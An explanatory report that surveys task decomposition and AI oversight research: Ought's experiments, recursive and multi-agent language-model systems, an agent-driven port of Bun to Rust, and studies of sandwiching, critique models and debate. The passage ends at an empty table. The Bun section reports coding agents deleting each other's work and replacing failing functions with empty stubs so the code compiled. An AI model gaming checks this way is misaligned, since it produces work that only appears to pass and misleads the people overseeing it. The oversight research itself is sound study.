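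The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours would have been enough for at least 32.

That comparison is unfair to the relay because the players divided their time among many problems. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so those problems received at most 50 minutes of work, and a single programmer might not have solved them in that time either. Ought also didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and its players had no practice at dividing a problem among strangers. It therefore concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay, at least on problems like these. The project's leader later said he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame.

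The players' notes are more informative than their score. Players made the most progress when someone had left them a step they could do without understanding the whole problem. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. Players also began to mark their notes with square brackets and crossed-out text to show the next person what to read and what to skip. On some problems they spent whole turns tidying the document and writing out the next steps.

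Where nobody did this, the notes became a burden. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but not what to do next. On a few problems, reading the notes took this player the full ten minutes.

The longest chain failed for another reason. Its players had to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by one, so their program recorded which digits each number had used. One line failed to mark the first digit as used. The mistake survived until the last of 41 players, after nearly seven hours of work, and probably helped to prevent a solution. Players couldn't leave a note to fix the line because nobody knew it was wrong, and a newcomer had to understand both the problem and the program before suspecting it.

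The relay tested only part of factored cognition. Players could see everything their predecessors had written but lacked the time to take it in. They also worked one after another, so nobody could hand out several subquestions and combine the replies.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its second experiment, reported in 2020, Ought hid most of the material from each worker to test whether a group could judge a claim about a film review that none of them had read. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

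Each judge saw one step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument had about four steps, and each step received seven or eight judgements on average. When judges saw only the main claim, they could not tell true claims from false ones, so any success had to come from the arguments.

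Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. To turn their estimates into a pass or a fail, Ought had to decide which estimate to use, from the lowest to the highest, and how high it had to be to pass. The table shows how much these choices mattered. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the group accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that the group judged correctly.

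| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| A fairly low one (25th percentile) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The middle one (median) | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought found the settings in the top row afterwards, by searching for those that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Because Ought searched and tested on the same 49 arguments, new arguments would probably give worse results. The precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted claims, 10 of them true, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, not much worse than the bottom row.

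The best settings let one of the most sceptical judges decide each step. This makes sense because judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false.

In one case, the judge accepted a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it described the characters as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as other remarks in the review made clear, such as a mention that one of them had finished college. But these remarks were scattered through the review, and the second expert could reply only with short quotations. A judge who had read the whole review would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

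True claims often failed because the evidence was indirect. One reviewer praised a film without calling it good, by describing how a decent woman called Ruth puts up with a racist, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, so an expert could not support the claim with a few short quotations. Of the 12 true claims that failed when Ought used the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, half failed partly because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect.

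Ought expects larger trees to help because each step could be simpler. But under the weakest-step rule, longer arguments give judges more chances to reject a true claim. If judges independently pass each sound step 81% of the time, a true claim with 4.2 steps will pass 42% of the time, the same as the recall in the top row of the table. With 20 steps, it would pass less than 2% of the time. To keep recall at 42%, judges would have to pass about 96% of sound steps, so splitting the argument further helps only if it makes each step much easier to judge. The experiment has so far shown little sign that it does. When judges saw the main claim with quotations and no subclaims, the best settings gave an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought could not say whether the extra level of subclaims had made a real difference.

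### Giving workers a picture of the whole

Ought's judges might have done better with a summary of the review. Crowdsourcing researchers had already tried something similar. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) had online workers rate the importance of each scene in a short detective story and a 104-minute film. In the story, two police officers leave a man in a burning flat and later disagree about whether he was already dead, because one remembers his skin as warm and the other as cold. The officer who found him warm had just been handling snow, while the other had touched a hot wall. A worker who reads only the snow scene has no reason to rate it as important.

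Verroios and Bernstein solved this with a tree of summaries. Some workers each summarised a few neighbouring scenes, others combined those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole plot. A second set of workers started at the top of the tree and rated each part after reading the summaries above it, and no scene could score higher than the part of the plot it belonged to.

The researchers compared the resulting list of important scenes with one from four experienced freelancers who had read or watched everything. They also tested workers who saw only four scenes and workers who saw the whole film or story. For the six most important scenes, the tree's choices matched the freelancers' significantly more often than did those of workers who saw only four scenes. The tree did about as well as people who had watched the whole film, but people who had read the whole story still did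 better than the tree.

A one-paragraph summary can provide most of the benefit. On the story, workers who received only the top summary and their own scenes did about as well as workers who had the full tree. On the film, workers without the full tree did worse, probably because a short summary leaves out more of a film's plot.

However, the tree cost $210 for the film, compared with $80 for workers who watched the whole thing and $60 for workers who saw isolated scenes. For a two-hour film, paying a few people to watch it would be better. The method makes sense only for material too long for one person, such as a ten-season television series, but to test it on a series, the researchers would have had to pay people to watch every episode for comparison.

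Summaries also depend on earlier workers recognising what matters. In *Dropping the Baton?*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers 15 fictional intelligence reports and asked them to find the target of a planned bombing. The work had five stages, from choosing the relevant reports to writing up the answer. In three runs, each stage used the previous stage's output, and no run found the right target, the New York Stock Exchange. Workers had discarded two relevant reports because these mentioned the terrorists only by false names, which a different report explained. Later workers therefore never saw the facts in the discarded reports.

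Later workers corrected some earlier mistakes by dropping some of the irrelevant material, which they could not connect to the attack. Two runs also arrived at places close to the right one. The third run did not, even though each worker saw all the material for a stage at once. More context is therefore not always better, though this is only one run on a mystery that is hard even for a dedicated analyst.

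Crowds have done better on questions whose parts depend less on each other. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), a university news release, describes a system in which workers researched 11 practical questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. A tip about using a plunger is useful whatever another worker finds out about drain cleaner. A program sorted the workers' findings, gave out new tasks and outlined an article. Paid reviewers rated the articles above leading web pages on the same questions, except on travel. Each article cost about $100.

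### Do hard problems split in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's failure was predictable from how badly people in ordinary companies split up hard thinking. He called his essay an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view, but his arguments are worth taking seriously.

Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a better contract. He had seen the same thing in technology companies, where a designer who could program did much better than a designer and a programmer working together. Companies have long had a financial incentive to solve this problem.

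An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described why this happens. On his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the software, and a problem with a chip sometimes disappeared once someone realised the customer needed something else. He thought ten people could design such a product if they constantly explained things to each other, but 100 people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

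Wentworth also thinks that large groups struggle to work out which contributions helped and which did harm. He argues that this problem, which economists call assigning credit, is at least as much about information as about selfishness. Economists usually focus on selfishness, since everyone wants more credit. Another participant supported him with a story about his shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and visitors. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. The negotiations nearly stopped, because each person could see from the price what their plans cost the others.

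His most original argument is about HCH, the idealised tree in which a person consults copies of themselves. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a convincing but mistaken argument. The worker above is convinced and passes it on. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive ones are the most likely to move up at each level. The message that reaches the top may then be extremely persuasive without being true, even if every worker was honest. This is worse than random error because adding workers produces more such messages to select from.

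Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that human organisations are a poor guide to HCH. Nearly all economic theories of why organisations waste effort assume that members want different things. If everyone shared one goal, as copies of the same person might, most of the waste those theories describe would disappear. In the ideal version of HCH, the copies also work for free, so the labour needed to coordinate them matters much less. Dai is sceptical of HCH himself, but he thought Wentworth had not explained why a shared goal and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

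Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing, and that they still had plenty of coordination problems. That is some evidence against Dai's first point but not his second, since start-ups have to pay their staff.

Before anyone played the relay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted that it could slow down work on one of the harder problems more than 50-fold. He still thought Wentworth was too pessimistic, because a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, but if every worker is a copy of the same AI system, developers need to work out a good procedure only once. Wentworth accepted this point and said researchers should test such procedures on people. Shah also thought the relay would have been much more promising with 30 minutes per player.

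Other critics pointed out that companies and markets split up a lot of work, and that large companies achieve things no individual could. Wentworth agreed that many problems can be split, but he doubted that a project as large as making AI safe could avoid every problem that can't be split. He also noted that 100 people working for a month use 100 times as much labour as one person, so they should achieve more even if they divide the work badly.

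Companies are weak evidence for either side. Their employees know what the product is for, learn about it for years and can ask a colleague when something looks odd, so their successes do not show that strangers with ten minutes could do the same. Companies' failures may come partly from rivalries that copies would not have. The experiments are more relevant, and they support Wentworth's view that splitting work makes performance worse when the pieces depend on each other. But they also show that a good summary or a clear next step can recover much of what is lost, and Wentworth gives this too little weight.

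Persuasive errors seem to be a real danger. Ought's judges believed many false claims that looked plausible one step at a time, and they had only a few steps to judge. Workers who could test answers in the real world would be harder to fool, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. Experiments would help with questions about chemistry or software, but much less with questions that nobody can test quickly.

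### What happened to the experiments

Ought did not continue the relay. In 2019 it ran experiments with Mosaic, its software for splitting a question into a tree of parts, where each user sees only one part. After the film reviews, it wanted to test deeper trees and arguments about whole collections of books, but it does not seem to have published such an experiment with people. By 2022 it was using language models to carry out the steps.

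One likely reason is the amount of human work required. Ought needed 2,722 human judgements to test short arguments about 51 film reviews, and each further level would have multiplied the number of steps. A language model can answer that many questions in minutes, and researchers can change the instructions and rerun the experiment the same day.

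## Does splitting up a task help language models?

Splitting a task helps language models when each piece can be done with little knowledge of the others and its result can be checked before other pieces rely on it. A small model completed a puzzle of more than a million moves this way without a mistake. But splitting has made models much worse at planning, where every step constrains the rest, and it wastes time on questions that one model could answer directly.

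### How errors add up

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if every step must be right.

Now suppose the model attempts each step three times, and a program keeps the answer that at least two attempts agree on. If the attempts fail independently, two or more of them will be wrong on only about 3 steps in 10,000. The whole task then succeeds 97% of the time but takes three times as much work.

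The vote has to happen at each step. If the model instead wrote out all 100 steps three times, at least two of the three answers would be right only 30% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Splitting a task into small steps helps partly because a program can catch an error before it affects the later steps.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the attempts failing independently. A model that misreads a step once may misread it the same way every time, and then the wrong answer wins the vote. The table shows results for the same 100-step task if the model always fails on certain steps and its other mistakes are random.

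| Share of mistakes that every attempt repeats | Success with three votes per step | Highest success with any number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Almost 100% |
| A tenth | 88% | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

If half of the mistakes are shared, voting removes less than half of the risk of failure, and adding more votes barely helps. In *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of methods that use more computing on each answer, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise note that majority voting in general assumes the most frequent answer is right. This may be false when many attempts follow the same tempting but mistaken reasoning. Using a different model for each vote might help, but different models can share mistakes too. In the noisy-photograph experiment described earlier, the judgements of two neural networks were more alike than those of a network and a person.

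### Early tests

In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were too long for it to read at once. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. During training, people judged the summaries of individual parts quickly because they didn't have to read the whole book. Other people, who had read the books, rated the finished summaries out of seven. Roughly 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, about the average for summaries written by people, and roughly 15% scored a 5. Splitting the task made the training possible, but most of the finished summaries were well below human quality.

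The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, and had a program check the answers. In one condition, the model saw ten examples solved step by step and wrote out its own steps. In another, it saw only questions and answers and had to answer immediately.

| Levels of nesting | Right when written out in steps | Right when answered directly |
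|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Including steps makes the text longer, which also gives the model more computation. To test whether this explained the gain, EleutherAI padded the direct questions with blank spaces to the same length. The model did no better, so the steps themselves must have helped. But the share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80% as the nesting got deeper, and one wrong step usually spoiled the final answer.

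EleutherAI also tried something closer to factored cognition, in which separate calls to GPT-3 split a calculation into branches and recombined the results. This raised accuracy from 3% to 22% on the easiest problems, but only from 0% to 1% on the hardest. The published example prompt contains wrong intermediate results (it gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38), which may have lowered these scores. On multiple-choice word problems, showing the model worked steps made almost no difference. It scored between 21% and 22%, about the same as guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the steps left out the hard part, figuring out what to calculate.

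Anthropic reported in 2023 that splitting up a question can make a model's reasoning easier to trust. Its researchers had a model break a question into subquestions, answer each in a separate context (the text a model can see while it works), and then combine the answers. They tested whether the stated reasoning determined the answer, for instance by inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. Using separate contexts made the reasoning considerably more faithful in this sense than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It also made the model less accurate, though still more accurate than when it answered at once. The loss of accuracy may be worthwhile for someone who wants to supervise a model.

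### A million steps without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least seven moves with three disks and 1,048,575 with 20. Leading models of 2025 could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more.

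Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. They called the model separately for each move, giving it the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position. A program collected responses until one had three more votes than any other, then passed that response to the next call.

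If p is the chance that one response is right and k is the lead a response needs to win, the chance that the right one wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong responses agree with each other. If p is 99.9%, which is close to the model's accuracy when it answered briefly, the model would almost certainly fail within the first few thousand moves with one response per move. It would finish the whole puzzle 35% of the time with a required lead of two, and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

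Splitting the task into larger pieces would have cost far more. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and has to produce 1,000 moves in one response, only about one response in 20,000 will be entirely right. By the paper's formulas, a reliable solution would then cost thousands of times as much as with one move per response.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted instead of trying to repair them. Such responses were often signs of confusion, and those longer than about 700 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding both kinds of response reduced the number of moves on which two attempts were both wrong, but there were still more of these moves than there would be if the errors were independent.

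One move took 18 votes. In the wrong responses that the paper prints for this move, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. These responses proposed the same illegal move but disagreed about where the disks would end up. That split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won, but a slightly more consistent misreading could have ended the run.

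The experiment is strong evidence that voting on small steps can control errors, but the puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every move had exactly one right answer. A newcomer taking over after half a million moves needed to know nothing about them except the last move and the current position of the disks. In Ought's relay, a programmer who took over ten pages of someone else's notes had no such summary. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, though the experiment was meant to test the method.

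In a smaller experiment, agents had to work out how to split the task themselves. Some proposed ways of dividing a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. Multiplication has a well-known method, so it is still unclear whether agents can find good splits for unfamiliar problems.

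### Letting a model divide its own reading

Language models tend to get worse as their input gets longer, even when it all fits in their context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by never showing the model the whole input. A program stores the text and gives the model only its length and opening. The model writes code to search the text or split it up, and the code can send pieces to helper models with a question about each. Ought's pointers similarly let a worker pass on material without reading it.

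Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the helper. The table gives scores out of 100. With three levels, helpers can call their own helpers, which can also call helpers.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Stored text, no helpers | One level of helpers | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large program | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Questions needing several of 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
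| Labelling nearly every entry in a list and totalling the labels | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they were far too long for it to read. Most of the improvement there came from searching the stored text, and the helpers added little. The helpers mattered on the two list tasks, where the model had to judge almost every line, which a keyword search couldn't do. These judgements were nearly independent, so they were easy to divide among the helpers.

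Deeper trees did not consistently help. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, a second level of helpers lowered the score on the labelling task from 48 to 26 but raised the score on the documents from 45 to 68. Qwen3-Coder made more coding mistakes than GPT-5, and those mistakes could spread further with every extra level. Each task had few questions (20 for the pairs), so small differences in these scores mean little.

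Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other open models and found that helpers could make a system slower and less accurate on an easy task, such as finding a number hidden in a long text. On that task, DeepSeek v3.2 alone was always right and took an average of 3.6 seconds. With one level of helpers it was right 85% of the time and took 89 seconds, and with two levels it was right 70% of the time and took almost six minutes. In one case, the system was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

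On the labelling task, Kimi K2 scored 87% alone and 60% with helpers. Wang also reports that DeepSeek's score rose from 0% to 42% with helpers, but this is poor evidence of a gain, because the model working alone had found answers but written them in the wrong format. Each result comes from one run of 20 questions, so the sizes of all these changes are uncertain, though the evidence that using helpers took longer is stronger.

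How the model divides a problem can matter more than whether it does. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems whose parts depended on one another. On its own, the model solved 39%. With stored text and helpers it solved 51%, and when the researchers also gave it hints on how to split the problems, it solved 66%. The averages hide a large difference between subjects:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With helpers | With helpers and hints |
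|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |

Helpers made the model much worse at mathematics and computer science when it had no hints, but with hints it did better than the unaided model in every subject. Splitting up a task therefore seems to be a separate skill that models can learn. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model dividing up tasks, its scores on other tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast.

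### One agent or several?

Several agents usually use more computing power than one, so a fair comparison has to give both the same computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared them this way across 260 combinations of agents and tasks. Agents that coordinated without a central manager did 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information on changing websites, where several could explore different pages at once. On planning tasks, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

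Planning a journey is hard to split up because the choices depend on each other. The train's arrival time affects which hotels the traveller can reach, and the hotel's location affects which morning meetings are possible. An agent that books only the hotel needs to know about the train and the meetings, or it may make a booking that someone else has to change.

Sharing background knowledge among agents uses up part of the token budget. Suppose a task comes with 10,000 tokens of background and a total budget of 100,000. A single agent that reads the background has 90,000 tokens left for the work. If five agents split the budget equally and each reads the background, they have 50,000 left between them, and any messages they send each other reduce that further. A shorter briefing saves tokens but may leave out a fact that turns out to matter.

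Information can also get lost when the answer to a subproblem is returned. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that pauses, solves a subproblem in a fresh context, and then continues with only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trains models to work the same way. This keeps the main context short, but the model continues without anything the answer leaves out.

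Checking matters as much as communication. In the comparison at equal budgets, agents that worked independently, with nothing to catch their mistakes, amplified errors 17-fold. Most of the models in that study are now old, and newer ones may coordinate better. They may also have less need to coordinate, since the study found that the drawbacks of coordination tend to outweigh its benefits when a single agent already does well.

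### Moving half a million lines of code

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with about 50 agent workflows, or repeating sequences of assigned work. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. For much of the project, Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

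Zig programmers must free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner chose to translate the existing design closely so that each new file would match an old one.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide for the other agents. Another workflow determined how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, so they couldn't rely on its explanation.

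According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days. Sumner said, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which a program sorted by component and gave to the agents as a list of jobs. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through the failing tests until they all passed.

This task was easy to split because the old program specified exactly what each piece should do, and the shared guide supplied most of the context an agent needed. However, some parts of the program depended on each other in circles, and Sumner had to run extra workflows to untangle them.

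Checking the code was even easier, because Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, and so worked on both versions. On one system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. When the tests could catch an error, nobody had to rely on an agent's argument that its code was correct.

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the move introduced and that the tests and reviewers missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. The Rust version of that check is left out of released builds, so the program stopped adding the file. The translator and both reviewers were copies of Claude, so the similar-looking code may have misled all of them. Voting can miss correlated errors of this kind.

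Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and that the AI cost around $165,000 at list prices. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he is not a neutral judge. But the result is in real use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in Anthropic's coding tool, many of them from Bun. The project had no comparison with fewer agents, so we can't tell from it how much the elaborate splitting helped.

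### What was left for the engineer

Sumner wrote little of the new code, but he decided what the agents should do and watched them for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code. Early on, agents sharing a folder kept hiding or deleting each other's unfinished work, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later he asked for code that compiled, and some agents replaced the failing functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

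He could not read a million lines of changes either. He compared samples of the old and new code, and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences and that the tests were not being skipped. Then he decided to adopt the new version, but waited before releasing it.

This took a lot of expertise. Sumner had written the original Bun and had moved a large program between languages by hand before, so he could tell when a translation looked plausible but wasn't good. Yang and colleagues describe a similar division of labour as a common compromise, in which people outline the main steps and the model works out the details. A plan made by people is more predictable, while a model can adapt its plan to the question but may skip a necessary step.

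Sumner also had years of tests to rely on. Someone designing a new program has no old version to match, and must decide what each piece should do before an agent can check it. If the agents also write the tests, they can make the same mistake in both the tests and the code, and the tests will pass anyway.

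## Can AI help people judge work they could not judge alone?

AI can help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, but part of the gain often comes from agreeing with an AI that is mostly right. In two large experiments, people who saw an AI's answers and reasons caught fewer of its mistakes, and catching mistakes is a supervisor's main job. Showing people evidence and opposing arguments seems to do less harm than giving them a verdict, but the benefits so far are modest.

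### The sandwiching test

To test a method of supervision, researchers need to know the right answers, but they won't know them once an AI system knows more than every expert. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach called sandwiching to rehearse that situation. Researchers pick a field in which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

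Cotra's example is medicine. A language model is trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on a great deal of debunked research and bad advice. Cotra asks whether people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first, simplified experiment of this kind. People chatted with an Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a 5,000-word story, which people had only five minutes to read, while the model had the full text.

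| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did much better than the model alone and much better than they did without it, though not as well as the experts. According to the participants' notes, on exam questions they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. On the stories, they asked for quotations, which they could look up.

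The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers also left out one person from each task. These two people had scored 84% and 89% alone, well above the model. Leaving them out was defensible because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but they were also the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor could not, although their scores hardly improved as they went along. When the four remaining people's combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

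### Agreeing with the AI

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, offer a less flattering explanation of these results. They reanalysed the conversations and found that on exam questions people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Some of the gain could therefore come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy produces synergy without anyone judging the model's reasoning, and its benefit shrinks as models learn what people know. But people probably talked for longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model further was useless.

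Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model, an OpenAI system from 2023, was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three of each person's four questions.

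Participants guessed first, then questioned the model for as long as they liked. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

The researchers had expected confirmation bias, because a supervisor who believes that an AI is usually right may favour evidence that supports its answer. To counter this, they had half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. These participants moved less towards the model's own answer and were right more often when it was wrong. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly better, at 73% compared with 69%. The finding about the model's wrong answers also needs repeating, because it comes from an unplanned analysis of one question per person.

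In a second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Advice from GPT-4 on what to research did not help overall. Searching the web is a weak check on an answer if the reader mostly looks for evidence that supports it.

### Pointing out flaws

A model can also help by critiquing work, which means listing what is wrong with it. This depends on people recognising flaws that they would not have found themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human-written criticisms of short summaries. They then asked readers to list every fault in a summary of a longer text. Some readers also saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

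Readers with the model's help listed about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They may simply have accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw. Readers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

The writers of those summaries judged 71% of readers' criticisms valid when the readers had help and 73% when they did not. With help, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Readers therefore made about two more valid criticisms for each additional invalid one.

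The models also seemed to detect flaws that they did not describe, so their criticisms could not help a supervisor find those flaws. When choosing the best of several answers, a model chose better by using its own yes-or-no estimate of whether each contained a flaw than by using the severity of its written criticisms. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, from a model of the GPT-4 family. To get programs with known bugs, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded CriticGPT for writing critiques like those they preferred.

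CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons.

But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list found about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered its list. For the same number of false alarms, the team found more real bugs than the model alone, which is a useful kind of synergy.

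The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique did so in only 6% of cases. This comparison overstates the critic's effect because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

Both critics are now old, and the code they reviewed was short. The agents that checked Bun's translation also reviewed code, but over half a million lines of it, and they missed some bugs that the translating agent had missed too.

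### Letting two models argue

A person who hears from only one model has little protection against a persuasive mistake. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. They assumed it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a model trained to win debates should learn to argue for the truth.

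Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters and advisers, some human and some AI, could read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate claims about COVID-19.

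The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

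| Experiment | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
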